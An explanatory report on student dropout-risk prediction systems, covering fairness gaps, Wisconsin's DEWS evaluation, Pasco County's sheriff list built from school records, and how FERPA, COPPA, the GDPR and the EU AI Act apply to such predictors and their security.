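| Group | Earned a degree, but the model predicted failure | Did not earn one, but the model predicted success |
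|---|---|---|
| Black students | 19% | about 33% |
| Hispanic students | 21% | 28% |
| White students | 12% | 65% |
| Asian students | 6% | 73% |

A college that used these predictions for admissions or scholarships would wrongly turn away Black and Hispanic students more often. If it used them to offer advising, it would overlook 65% of the White students who needed it but only a third of the Black students who did. Gándara and colleagues therefore distinguish a statistical gap from unfairness in practice. A model that predicts worse outcomes for Black students could direct more financial aid to them.

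The pattern also resembles the one in groups A and B, where the group with more failures had more false alarms and fewer missed students. Some of the gap may therefore come from different graduation rates. The study's four fairness measures can't show whether it does, because none of them measures whether a prediction of failure is equally likely to be right for each group.

The researchers also tried standard methods for reducing bias. Those built into training reduced the disparities in predictions, but no method removed the disparities in either predictions or accuracy. In a follow-up, *Using AI to predict student success in higher education* (2025), Gándara and Anahideh again judge correcting for bias during training more effective than correcting the data. Adding a privacy method to training can also widen gaps between groups, as it did between men and women in the Open University records.

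The researchers built all of these models themselves and trained them on people who left high school in about 2004. The study shows what commonly used features tend to produce, but it doesn't measure harm at any college.

### Does a flag help the student?

False alarms would matter less if flags clearly helped the students who needed them. The best estimate of the flags' effect in Wisconsin uses a *regression discontinuity*, which compares people just on either side of a cutoff. With a margin of 0.03, the cutoff between yellow and red was a score of about 0.755. Students scoring 0.754 and 0.756 are practically alike, but only the first gets a red label. A jump in graduation rates at the cutoff therefore probably comes from the label and whatever the school did because of it.

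Perdomo and colleagues applied this to 1,888 students within 0.01 of that line, all in districts that opened the dashboard at least once a year. A red label instead of a yellow one raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2 to 11.6). A yellow label instead of a green one raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1).

The Markup summarized this as no effect on graduation, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. The estimate is compatible with no effect, a slight harm or a very large benefit. The study would have needed roughly twice as many students near the line to exclude zero with an estimate of that size. The larger values are also doubtful, because changing a color on a list seems unlikely to raise graduation by five points, which in Wisconsin is about the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation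 and one at the 85th.

The method measures the effect of the color only for students near the line. A comparison around 0.755 doesn't show whether the list helped a student with a score of 0.30, who was clearly red. If schools gave the same support to students with yellow and red labels, DEWS could also have helped both groups without producing a jump at the line.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the state gave schools no set instructions for acting on the scores and collected no systematic data on the help that followed. It is also unclear how many districts used the predictions. About two-thirds of districts logged in each year, but a district can log in and download the list without acting on it. Only 38% of the 80 districts that answered The Markup's survey said they used the predictions.

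Two earlier randomized trials tested whole early warning systems, including staff procedures. Perdomo and colleagues summarize both:

- In 2014, the US Department of Education began a trial in 73 schools with about 38,000 students in three Midwestern states, and assigned about half of the schools to adopt a system. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence, but no fewer suspensions or low grade averages. Many had struggled to put the system into practice.
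- A trial in 41 schools, published in 2019, ran for two years and reached similar conclusions.

These trials randomly assigned which schools got a system, so the comparison doesn't depend on students near a cutoff. But they ended too early to measure graduation.

No randomized trial of a school early warning system appears to have come out in 2025 or 2026. *Stabilising Learner Trajectories* (2025), a study of AI-guided support in higher education, says that large trials remain uncommon for ethical and practical reasons. It cites a 2021 study in which coaching guided by predictions helped community college students stay enrolled, though the effect varied between groups. It also cites a 2024 study that compared similar students with and without an early alert and found short-term gains in performance. Coaching may well help, but a trial of coaching doesn't show that the prediction was needed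 to choose whom to coach.

The ethical objection to trials, that some students have to go without help, is weaker where help is already scarce. If a school has 50 places and 100 students with nearly the same score, drawing lots is at least as fair as ranking them by tiny differences in score, and it would let the school test whether the help works.

### Rationing help by risk

Suppose the invented district has 300 tutoring places for its 1,500 flagged students. Giving them to the 300 students with the highest scores assumes that the students at greatest risk gain the most from tutoring. If tutoring raised the chance of graduating by 2 percentage points for students with scores near 0.90 and by 10 points for those with scores near 0.30, giving all 300 places to the first group would produce 6 extra graduates, while giving them to the second would produce 30.

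These effects are made up, and the real ones could be the reverse. The district can't learn which is true from a risk predictor, because the predictor estimates what will happen to a student, not how much tutoring would change it. To find out, the district would have to record who got help, what kind, and how they did afterward. It might still choose to help the students in the worst position on grounds of fairness, but it would then know how much overall improvement it was giving up.

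### Choosing schools instead of students

Perdomo and colleagues also question whether Wisconsin needed individual scores. They trained one model on everything known about each student and another only on facts about the student's school and district, such as average test scores, size, spending and local income. They used about 160,000 students for training and 40,000 for testing, then examined the 11% whom each model put at greatest risk, the same share that DEWS labelled red.

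| The 11% at greatest risk | All features | School and district features only |
|---|---|---|
| Graduated on time | 61% | 68% |
| Attendance rate | 88% | 91% |
| Average test scores, in standard deviations below the mean | about 1.1 | about 0.7 |
| Male | nearly 63% | 52.5% |

The individual model found a group at somewhat higher risk, as expected. Perdomo and colleagues argue that this hardly matters for helping students. If some form of help raises a student's chance of graduating by five percentage points, it will produce about 50 extra graduates per 1,000 students on either list, because almost every student on both lists has room to improve by that much.

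This assumes that the help adds the same number of points for everyone. Suppose instead that it prevents one in eight failures. Of 1,000 students on the individual list, 390 would fail without help, so it would prevent about 49 failures. Of 1,000 on the school-based list, 320 would fail without help, so it would prevent 40. Using individual scores would then prevent nearly a quarter more failures. Perdomo and colleagues found no differences in the effect between several groups of students, but their estimates are too imprecise to show which assumption is right.

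Choosing which schools to help, rather than which students, also allows for smaller classes or better buildings, which can't be given to one student at a time. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union, whom García Mathewson interviewed for *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report*, points out that aggregate data can protect both privacy and civil rights where it serves the purpose. A district that holds no individual scores can't leak them or use them to give a student a red label.

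School-based targeting misses struggling students in successful schools. About 10% of the students in the test were not on the school-based list, although the individual model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating. Perdomo and colleagues reply that these students attend schools where staff have more time to spare. That is probably true in general, but it does not help a student whom the staff overlook. School-based targeting would also be more vulnerable to the concentrated label tampering in the invented district. A school that falsely recorded 200 non-graduates as graduates could lose support for all its students.

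The result depends on how Wisconsin's students are distributed. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of its students who leave without a diploma, and more than 90% of the students in those five schools qualify for free or reduced-price lunch. If ten schools each had the same 10% failure rate, knowing which one a student attended would reveal nothing about that student's risk of failing. Perdomo and colleagues think their finding might hold in Minnesota or Illinois but warn against applying it to places such as New York City. They presented the study at a computing conference in June 2025, and it does not seem to have been repeated elsewhere.

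### Lower expectations

A high-risk label is supposed to get the student help so that they graduate, which would make the prediction wrong. But the label could also make the prediction come true. A teacher who sees the label might recommend an easier course, the student might learn less in it, and the next score might be lower as a result.

The direct evidence from Wisconsin is testimony from Mia Townsend and Maurice Newton, two Black students at a high school near Milwaukee who learned about DEWS from a reporter. Newton wrote that the words "high risk" do not motivate students to graduate. Townsend said a counselor, citing earlier grades, would not recommend advanced courses. Townsend took two anyway, with encouragement from Newton and family, and enjoyed them.

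This account does not connect the counselor's advice with a DEWS score. It shows how a well-meant judgment based on past grades can keep a student out of a course they can handle, and makes it plausible that a red label would add to the pressure. No controlled study appears to have tested whether DEWS labels changed teachers' expectations.

The graduation estimates put a rough limit on how much harm a red label did by discouraging students. The lower end of the interval is a 2-point drop in the graduation rate for students who just got red compared with those who just got yellow, so a large net harm to graduation is unlikely for students near the line. The label could still have done smaller harm, or substantial harm that extra help offset. The estimates also don't measure distress or show whether students who graduated on time took less demanding courses.

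Venzke argues that stigma is a potential civil-rights violation if no demonstrable benefit, such as higher graduation rates, offsets it. On this view, the school must prove the benefit, rather than students having to prove the harm. That seems right for a label the students never asked for and, in many cases, did not know about. Schools could still use early warning systems, but they would have to check whether the flagged students benefited.

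Some precautions are easy to take. The hypothetical district could show flags only to the counselors who arrange help, and delete each flag once the student is back on track. It could also replace the word "risk" with the reason for the flag, such as "Missed 18 days, needs a call home." Counselors can act on that wording, whereas a red dot next to a name would mostly shape their opinion of the student.

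### Scores used for another purpose

According to The Markup, middle schools in Racine once used DEWS to choose students for a "Violence Free Zone" program, which included sending disruptive students to a separate classroom. DEWS estimated each student's chance of graduating on time. Its inputs included discipline, but also income, race and test scores, so a quiet student with low marks from a poor family could have looked like a candidate for the program.

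The harm from an error also depends on how the prediction is used. A false positive may give a student tutoring they don't need, but if the prediction is used to place students in a separate classroom, it takes a student out of ordinary lessons for no reason. A cutoff that accepts many false positives in order to miss few students is therefore sensible for tutoring but badly suited to separate classrooms. In Nevada, where scores direct state funding, an error can cost a school money.

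To fix this, a district has to decide in advance what the scores are for and require a new evaluation before anyone uses them for something else. Making the model more accurate won't solve the problem.

### Pasco County's list of possible offenders

In Pasco County, Florida, school records ended up in a police system. The Tampa Bay Times revealed in November 2020 that the sheriff's office kept a secret list of 420 schoolchildren who, according to its intelligence manual, could "fall into a life of crime". The office built the list by combining three sources:

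- the school district's early warning system, which tracked grades, attendance and behavior
- the state's child-welfare database, which included histories of abuse
- its own records, such as custody disputes, runaways and drug cases

The sheriff's system rated children in 16 categories as on track, at risk, off track or critical. Getting one D on a report card, missing school three times in a quarter or being a victim of abuse was enough for an "at risk" rating. These are simple rules, and the newspaper's account gives no sign of machine learning. David Kennedy, a criminologist whose research the manual cited, told the newspaper that such a method would pick out a large group of children, the vast majority of whom would never get into serious trouble. A more sophisticated model would have had the same problem, because the school records described students who might need help with school.

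The sheriff's office did not tell the children or their parents about the list. The school superintendent did not know about it either, though the district had given the office access to the data and was paying it $2.3 million a year for 32 deputies in schools. The office said it used the list only to help deputies offer mentoring and resources, and that the list also covered risks such as self-harm and becoming a victim of crime. The manual mentioned none of those other risks and encouraged deputies in schools to look for "the seeds of criminal activity".

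The deputies had permission to open the records under an agreement that required confidentiality and lawful use. Student Privacy Compass' *The Trouble With Pasco County’s Predictive Policing Program* argues that sharing the records more widely within the sheriff's office broke both that agreement and federal student-privacy law. The office maintained that its access was lawful.

The records also contained the schools' own errors. In March 2024, the US Justice Department announced a settlement with the school district after concluding that its schools had routinely punished students for behavior related to their disabilities, according to Disability Scoop's *Justice Department* (2024). In one case, a sixth-grader with autism was suspended several times in a month while the school ignored a plan that allowed breaks and headphones. The inquiry covered 2018 to 2022, which overlaps with the period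 when the sheriff's office was using discipline records to rate children. An unjustified suspension could therefore count as a sign of future crime. The district denied discriminating and said the investigation had begun with an allegation about data sharing and later changed focus.

### What happened in Pasco County afterward

On May 4, 2021, the school board approved a new agreement that ended school deputies' access to grades, attendance, discipline and the early warning system. An analyst on the threat-assessment team kept access to student information, and the sheriff's crime center could still use records other than grades for emergencies and threats to schools (Pasco County Schools, *Pasco Schools and Sheriff’s Office Update Agreement Regarding Information Sharing is Approved*, 2021). Staff had to log what they opened and why. In the same announcement, Sheriff Chris Nocco said the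 office had never used grades, attendance or discipline to label a child a future criminal, which is hard to reconcile with the manual.

The Associated Press (2021) reported that the change came while the federal Education Department was investigating whether the sharing was legal. No outcome appears to be public.

In March 2021, four residents sued over a related program in which deputies repeatedly visited the homes of people the office had identified as "prolific offenders", some of them teenagers. The court rejected the equal-protection claim because it did not regard the people targeted as a legally protected class, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Taylor v. Nocco*. The parties settled the rest of the case for $105,000 in December 2024, shortly before trial.

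In *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024), the plaintiffs' lawyers announced the result as an admission that the program had violated the Constitution. The agreement itself (Institute for Justice, 2024) is more mixed. It acknowledges that visits to the plaintiffs' homes went beyond what any member of the public may do and interfered with their family relationships and liberty. The sheriff promised not to bring back the program or anything substantially similar, but denied liability. The agreement also notes that the court had found the written policies not unconstitutional on their face.

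The settlement does not decide whether the sheriff's office could lawfully build its list from school records. In a separate case, the Council on American-Islamic Relations Florida had asked the office for data without names, and the office had refused to release any of it. A Florida appeals court ruled after the settlement that the office should have removed the confidential parts and released the rest. Without such data, nobody outside the office could check how many of the children it had rated went on to commit a crime.

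## How student-data law changes the threat model

The deputies in Pasco County opened school records with the district's permission, so a stronger password would not have kept them out. Whether to treat them as legitimate users or intruders was a legal question. The law also determines which parts of the system a school or vendor has a duty to protect, what staff may do in response to a score and, in Europe, which attacks a supplier must prepare for. Most of the rules below applied in December 2026, but the European rules on attacks will not apply until December 2027.

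### Who may see records under FERPA

The main American student-data law is the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) of 1974. It applies to schools, colleges and education agencies that receive money from US Department of Education programs, according to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. That includes nearly every public school, but not private schools that take no such money.

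FERPA protects *education records*, which directly relate to a student and which a school, or someone acting for it, maintains. Before disclosing identifiable information from these records, the school generally needs signed and dated consent from a parent, or from the student once the student turns 18 or starts college.

The invented district could hardly run its predictor if 10,000 families had to sign first. It relies on an exception for "school officials" with a legitimate educational interest in the records. Teachers and counselors qualify, and so can an outside company. The U.S. Department of Education's *Who is a “school official” under FERPA?* lists four conditions for an outside party:

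1. It does a job for which the school would otherwise use its own employees.
2. The school directly controls how it uses and maintains the records.
3. It uses identifiable information only for the purpose for which the school disclosed it, and follows the limits on passing it on.
4. It meets the criteria for a school official in the school's annual notice of FERPA rights.

A vendor that hosts the district's database and trains its predictor is doing the job the district hired it to do. If it also uses the identifiable records to build a product for other districts, it probably breaks the third condition and goes from authorized user to adversary. An access log would show nothing unusual, because the employees, passwords and servers are the same as before. A contract that names the models the vendor may train would at least let an auditor compare that list with what the vendor built.

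State education departments usually get records under a different exception, for auditing and evaluating education programs, which also requires no consent from families. EdLaw's *Disclosure conditions, the school-official exception, and redisclosure*, a copy of the rules as of September 1, 2026, still contains both exceptions.

### FERPA's limited security rules

FERPA's regulations require schools to use "reasonable methods" to ensure that officials can open only the records in which they have a legitimate interest. They don't require encryption or two-factor authentication, or specify how long schools must keep edit logs. They also don't require schools to tell families about a breach. Compliance is therefore poor evidence of security, because a district could comply and still have an attendance system that a student can log into by guessing a password.

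Families have few ways to enforce FERPA. They can file a complaint with the U.S. Department of Education, according to its *FERPA* page, but the Supreme Court ruled in *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002) that individuals cannot sue under FERPA's disclosure rules. The department first seeks voluntary compliance. Its strongest penalty for a school is to withhold federal money, which would also hurt the students whose privacy the school violated.

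The department can also bar an outside party that misuses a school's records from receiving more of them for at least five years. This ban is probably a greater threat to a vendor that depends on school contracts than a funding cut is to a school, because the government is reluctant to cut funding.

### Online services for children under 13

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) applies to commercial websites and apps that collect personal information online from children under 13. It does not cover the invented district's model, because ninth-graders are too old and staff enter the records. COPPA could apply to a predictor for sixth-graders that uses their clicks in a reading app.

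The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) amended the COPPA rule in 2025 and gave companies until April 22, 2026, to comply with most of the changes. Companies now need a written security program and retention policy, and may not keep children's data indefinitely. They also need separate parental consent to disclose the data to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC stated in its explanation of the rule that training AI is not integral. A reading-app company that passed children's click data to another firm to train a predictor would normally need this extra consent.

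The FTC has long allowed schools to consent on parents' behalf when a company collects data only for education. It proposed writing this into the amended rule but left it out of the final version, so the practice still rests mainly on guidance. An FTC case against Edmodo, a classroom platform, gives a more detailed picture of what the agency expects. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *United States v. Edmodo, LLC* (2023) allowed the company to rely on a school's permission only under a written agreement that:

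- limits the data to educational purposes, which excludes advertising and unrelated user profiles
- describes all the personal information the company collects and how it will use and disclose it
- has a school representative confirm their authority to give permission
- puts the data under the school's direct control.

The Edmodo order defines direct control more concretely than FERPA does. Schools must be able to review a child's data, stop further collection and have the company delete what it holds. The order binds only Edmodo, but a district could test any vendor against these terms by asking it to find and delete the data of one invented student.

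### A stricter state law

Many states have added their own rules, and New York's Education Law 2-d is among the stricter ones. It forbids vendors from selling student data or using it for marketing, requires them to encrypt it, and limits access within the company to people who need it to provide the service. The state's regulations also make the NIST Cybersecurity Framework the standard for school data security.

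New York also sets deadlines for reporting a breach. A vendor has at most seven calendar days after discovering it to tell the school or district. The district then has ten days to tell the state's chief privacy officer and generally 60 to tell the people affected. A vendor that took ten days to tell its customers, as PowerSchool did, would miss the first deadline.

A vendor that serves several states can have different legal duties for identical records. If it stores all its customers' data in one system, it makes sense to build that system to the strictest standard, since a single breach could expose records from every state.

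### Controllers and processors in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) divides responsibility between a *controller*, who decides why and how to use personal data, and a *processor*, who handles the data on the controller's behalf. For a predictor of student outcomes, the controller is usually the school or education ministry, and the vendor is a processor.

The processor must follow the controller's documented instructions, keep the data secure, get permission before hiring subcontractors, and delete or return the data when the contract ends. If it starts using the data for its own purposes, it becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal basis. The vendor that built a product for other districts would therefore answer directly to a European regulator, which could fine it, whereas FERPA enforcement would mainly target the school.

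European law also defines a breach more broadly: a *personal data breach* includes the accidental or unlawful alteration of data as well as its loss or disclosure. Suppose a student uses a clerk's password to delete six absences, and this removes another student's flag. The school must report this to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. Here the other student may lose tutoring, so the school should probably report it.

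New York's definition would cover the same incident, because an unauthorized person got into the records. It may not cover a deletion by a clerk using their own login, because it concerns unauthorized access, use and disclosure and does not mention alteration. FERPA would require no notice in either case.

The reporting rules may soon change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the deadline from 72 to 96 hours and requiring reports only for breaches likely to cause a high risk. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on October 21, 2026, that member states had agreed on their negotiating position. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that this position includes a new approach to reporting incidents. Member states still had to negotiate with the European Parliament. Svenskt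 Näringsliv's *Digital Omnibus*, an undated article from a Swedish business group, reports that a split in the Parliament's largest party had paused the talks there. The 72-hour rule applied in the meantime.

### Whether a score is an education record

A score stored under a student's name fits FERPA's definition of an education record well, because it is recorded information that directly relates to the student and that the school or its vendor maintains. The family can therefore ask to see it, and the school has up to 45 days to comply.

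The word "maintains" may leave some scores outside the definition. In *Owasso v. Falvo* (2002), the Supreme Court held that papers students grade for each other in class are not education records at that stage, because the school does not keep them the way it keeps files in a records room or a secure database. A dashboard that calculates a score whenever a counselor opens it, and stores nothing, might avoid the definition by similar reasoning. But the district would then have no record of what the counselor saw, which it would need if it later discovered tampering.

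Parents can also ask the school to correct a record that is inaccurate or misleading, and can request a hearing if it refuses. This works well for the model's inputs, where a family can show, for example, that the student was in class on six of the days marked absent. It probably works badly for the score, because the department does not regard FERPA as a way to overturn judgments, such as a grade that a teacher recorded correctly. If a score of 0.27 follows from accurate records, the school can argue that nothing needs correcting.

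FERPA gives the family no right to the formula either, because its four numbers summarize 10,000 students and do not directly relate to any one of them. But if a model file also held student records, as Wisconsin's did, the school would have to protect those records wherever it stored the file.

In Europe, a score attached to a named student is personal data. Calculating it counts as *profiling*, which the GDPR defines as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, such as their reliability or behavior. The student can get a copy of the score for as long as the school holds it, even if it isn't in a permanent file.

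### Whether weights are personal data

The model's weights are harder to classify. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, addressed them in December 2024. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) rejects the idea that training always turns personal data into anonymous numbers. A model is anonymous only if two things are very unlikely for anyone in the training data:

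- that someone could extract personal data about them from the model itself
- that someone could obtain such data, deliberately or by accident, by querying the model.

Under the opinion, the likelihood must be "insignificant". A regulator has to consider all the means that the school or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account the information an attacker might already have, the cost and time of an attack, and what current technology allows.

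The invented district's formula would almost certainly pass. One student's record barely changes any of its four weights, so neither the weights nor the scores reveal who was in the training data. A tabular foundation model that stores its training rows would almost certainly fail, because those rows are personal data.

Most real predictors fall in between, and the opinion sets a stricter test than many researchers do. The EDPB requires the likelihood to be insignificant "for any data subject", so a weak average result, like the one for the Open University models, is not enough. A college would need to test the most exposed students individually to argue convincingly that its model is anonymous.

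Someone who copies the model file has taken the vendor's property, whether or not the weights are anonymous. If the weights contain personal data, the theft is also a personal data breach, subject to the 72-hour notification deadline, and giving the file to a contractor counts as sharing student data. A district could list the model as an asset without knowing whether the weights contain personal data, but it would need to know that to write its response plan.

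White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the negotiating position member states agreed in October 2026 keeps the GDPR's existing definition of personal data and adds standards for pseudonymized data, from which names and similar identifiers have been removed.

### Orders to delete a model

American regulators can require a company to destroy a model without deciding whether the model contains personal data. In 2022, an FTC settlement over a weight-loss app for children required the company formerly called Weight Watchers to destroy algorithms derived from improperly collected data. The Edmodo order followed in 2023. The government alleged that Edmodo had collected children's information without valid consent and kept it longer than necessary, which Edmodo neither admitted nor denied.

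The order required Edmodo to delete any model or algorithm it developed, "in whole or in part", with information collected from children under 13 without parental consent or a school's authorization. Edmodo had 90 days to do this and confirm it under oath. It could keep material that another law or a court required it to preserve, such as evidence in a lawsuit.

The order had little effect on Edmodo. The FTC explained that the court suspended the $6 million penalty because the company could not pay, and Loeb & Loeb's *What EdTech Companies Can Learn From the FTC's Action Against Edmodo* (2023) notes that it had ceased operations. The order does not identify a particular model that Edmodo had to delete or indicate that any of its models predicted student outcomes. The case shows what the FTC can demand, but it shows little about how a deletion would work in a school that relied on the model.

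Suppose a vendor has a predictor in use that it trained on data from 10,000 sixth-graders, and it lacked valid permission for 200 of them. Because a clause like Edmodo's covers models built even "in part" from such data, the vendor would have to delete the whole model. It could presumably train a new one on the other 9,800 students, but only if it knew whose data had gone into the old one. The provenance records that help detect poisoning would also help the vendor work this out.

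For a school, such an order threatens availability even though there is no attacker. The vendor might have to withdraw its model mid-year, while counselors are using the scores. The district can prepare by keeping a simple rule in reserve, such as flagging every student who has missed a tenth of the year.

European regulators would treat the same vendor differently. According to the EDPB, if a company trains a model on unlawfully processed data but then ensures and can prove that the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to the model's operation, and the earlier violation should not make later use unlawful. The regulator can still punish the original violation and, in some cases, order the company to erase the model. If the model retains personal data, a school that buys it should check that the developer did not build it unlawfully, and check more thoroughly where the risk is greater.

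The American approach does more to remove the profit from breaking the rules, because the company loses the model even if the model leaks nothing. The European approach avoids destroying a useful model that endangers nobody, but it gives companies an incentive to collect data first and argue about anonymity afterward.

### When a score counts as a decision

Unlike FERPA, Article 22 of the GDPR limits what a school may decide based on a score. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if that decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

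A school might reply that a model only supplies information and that people make the decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a similar defense in December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. It told her the score and described its method in general terms, but it kept the factors and their weights secret and said that its customers made the decisions.

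The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, rejected that defense in three steps:

1. "Decision" has a broad meaning, which can include calculating a probability about someone.
2. SCHUFA calculated the probability automatically.
3. The probability significantly affected OQ, because a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

Calculating a score can therefore be the automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it. The court also worried about a gap in protection. If the lender alone had made a decision, OQ could have demanded an explanation only from the lender, which did not know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

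### A counselor who always follows the flag

Suppose the invented district were in the EU and its counselor moved all 1,500 flagged students into an easier math course. The counselor could overrule the model but never has.

The move is a decision, and it probably affects students significantly because it can close off later courses. An offer of tutoring that a family may decline probably would not affect them significantly. It is harder to tell whether a decision to move a student is "solely" automated when a person signs off on each one.

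The SCHUFA ruling suggests that the flag can itself count as an automated decision, because the counselor relies on it as heavily as anyone could. But SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies, and the court's concern about a gap in legal protection depended on that separation. In the district, the vendor calculates the flag on the school's behalf and the counselor works for the school, so a student can ask the school about both the flag and the counselor's use of it. A court might therefore decide that the ruling does not apply.

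The school would still have trouble defending the practice. Guidelines that European regulators adopted in 2018 treat a decision as solely automated if a person routinely applies the result without any real influence on it. The approval of all 1,500 flags is good evidence of that. Only 40% of the district's flags are correct, so a counselor who looked at students' work would surely have disagreed with some of them.

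The students without a flag are easier to overlook. If the counselor studies each flagged student carefully but never opens the files of the other 8,500, the software alone has excluded from help the 400 students it missed. Whether that effect is significant enough would depend on the kind of help. Missing a program that substantially raised the chance of graduating would be a stronger case than missing an afternoon homework club.

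If Article 22 applies, the school needs one of three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the student, a law authorizes it and includes safeguards, or the student has explicitly consented. A state school will usually need a law, because it has no such contract and a family may not feel free to refuse consent. Under the GDPR's introductory text, such decisions "should not concern a child". That text guides courts without binding them, but it would count against the school. The exceptions are narrower still for a model that uses race, as Wisconsin's did, or health data.

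### The right to an explanation

A person subject to such a decision also has a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, the CJEU ruled that this means an intelligible account of how the system actually used their data. The case concerned an Austrian phone company that refused someone a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. A complicated formula is not enough, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the result might be.

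Explanations of that kind also make a model easier to copy. If a student has a legal right to the explanation, they are authorized to see part of the model's logic, and the school can't treat every disclosure of it as a security failure. A vendor can still claim a trade secret, but a regulator or court then has to weigh that claim against the student's rights.

The Commission's proposed GDPR amendments included changes to Article 22. A draft of the member states' position dropped those changes, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a digital-rights network that welcomed their removal. The original Article 22 was still in force in December 2026.

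### Education predictors under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, puts the heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists four uses in education: deciding admissions or assigning people to schools; evaluating learning outcomes, including to steer a student's learning; assessing what level of education someone should receive; and detecting cheating in tests. Not every AI system in a listed sector is high-risk (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

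Dropout prediction is not on the list, so the classification depends on what the supplier intends the score to be used for.

| Intended use | Probably high-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing who gets into a vocational school | Yes | It decides admission |
| Moving students into an easier or harder course | Yes | It assesses the level of education they should receive |
| Predicting a course grade in order to choose a student's next exercises | Probably | It steers learning, though a forecast may not count as an evaluation |
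| Listing students at risk of dropping out so that staff can call home | Unclear | The score may not evaluate learning or decide the level of education |
| Dividing money among schools, as in Nevada | Probably not | It decides what schools receive, and none of the four uses mentions funding |

A supplier can normally argue that a listed system is not high-risk if it does only a minor task, such as preparing information for a person to assess. But this exemption never applies to systems that profile people, as student-risk predictors do by design.

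If a vendor sells a predictor only for phone calls home and a school uses it to place students in courses, the school may take on the supplier's duties. That gives a district a practical reason to write down each permitted use.

The Act applies only to "AI systems", which infer from their inputs how to produce an output. A fixed rule that flags students who miss a tenth of the year is not an AI system, but a vendor's ensemble of trees is. The invented district's logistic regression might not count either, because the Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 treat some uses of that method as basic data processing. The district could therefore avoid being covered by the Act by using a simple formula, but a clerk could falsify the formula's inputs as easily as those of an AI system.

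### The date moved to December 2027

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on July 27, postponed them to December 2, 2027, for the uses in Annex III. It did so because the technical standards and the national enforcement authorities were behind schedule. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the new date covers education.

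A supplier that lawfully puts the first copy of a system on the market before the deadline can keep selling the same design afterward without meeting the new requirements, unless the design changes significantly. New features might count as such a change, though new weights from yearly retraining might not. The original Act also required older systems meant for public authorities to comply by August 2030, which would eventually cover many school predictors.

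A vendor therefore has an incentive to release a product in November 2027 and then leave its design alone, even if a redesign would make it more secure. Schools buying a predictor in 2027 could remove that incentive by writing the new requirements into the contract.

Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has prohibited AI systems that predict solely from profiling whether someone will commit a crime. A European version of Pasco County's list might violate this ban if the list came from an AI system rather than simple rules.

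### Which attacks Article 15 covers

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Unlike most of the laws here, it names attacks on machine learning. Where appropriate, suppliers must take measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, inputs designed to make the model err, and attacks on confidentiality, which would include membership inference. Suppliers of systems that keep learning after release must also limit feedback loops, in which biased results affect later inputs.

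The article best fits attacks by outsiders, because it requires systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their results. It clearly covers a hacker who uses a stolen password to record 200 non-graduates as graduates in order to damage the model.

A principal who records the same false labels is an insider with permission to enter outcomes. The clause on data poisoning doesn't expressly exclude insiders, but it concerns attacks that try to manipulate the training data, and the principal may only want a better graduation rate. Article 10 covers this case better because it requires training data to be as free of errors as possible for the system's purpose, whatever caused the errors.

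The clerk's deletion of six absences is also an awkward fit for an input "designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which usually means something like an altered image that a model misclassifies. The district's model calculates the correct score for the number it is given, but that number is false because the record is wrong. A school that uses a high-risk system has a separate duty to ensure that the inputs it controls are relevant and representative, but this does not amount to checking each one against an attendance sheet.

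Schools must also keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits its purpose, and for at least six months. Six months would be too short for the invented district, where more than three years pass before outcomes can reveal a fault. The minimum applies to the predictor's own logs, but the deleted absences would appear in the student information system's logs.

A supplier may be able to show that its product meets the cybersecurity part of Article 15 by following another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers digital products in general. The product could be well protected against intruders, but a certificate would not show that the school's records are accurate.

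### Impact assessments and threat models

The GDPR requires a *data protection impact assessment* before any processing that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. Such processing includes extensive automated profiling that leads to significant decisions. The controller has to describe the processing and its purpose, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people, and set out measures to reduce them. If the remaining risk is high, the controller must consult the regulator before starting.

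An impact assessment overlaps with a security threat model but starts from the people in the data instead of the system's assets and adversaries. The table compares how each would normally treat five issues in the invented district.

| Issue | Impact assessment | Security threat model |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the district needs individual scores at all | Central, because the district must show necessity | Usually left out, because the system is taken as given |
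| Theft of the student database | Covers the harm to students | Covers the harm, the likely thieves and each way in |
| A counselor working out the formula | Relevant only if it could harm students | Covered as model extraction |
| 200 false graduation labels | Covered if the authors think of it | Covered as data poisoning |
| 900 students flagged wrongly | Covered as a risk of profiling | Left out unless the model includes harm without an attacker |

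An impact assessment and a threat model cannot replace each other. The assessment may cover tampering in one sentence about "appropriate access controls" and omit that the person most likely to tamper is a clerk with authorized access. A threat model can describe every route to the attendance table without addressing whether a list of struggling schools would work as well as a list of struggling students.

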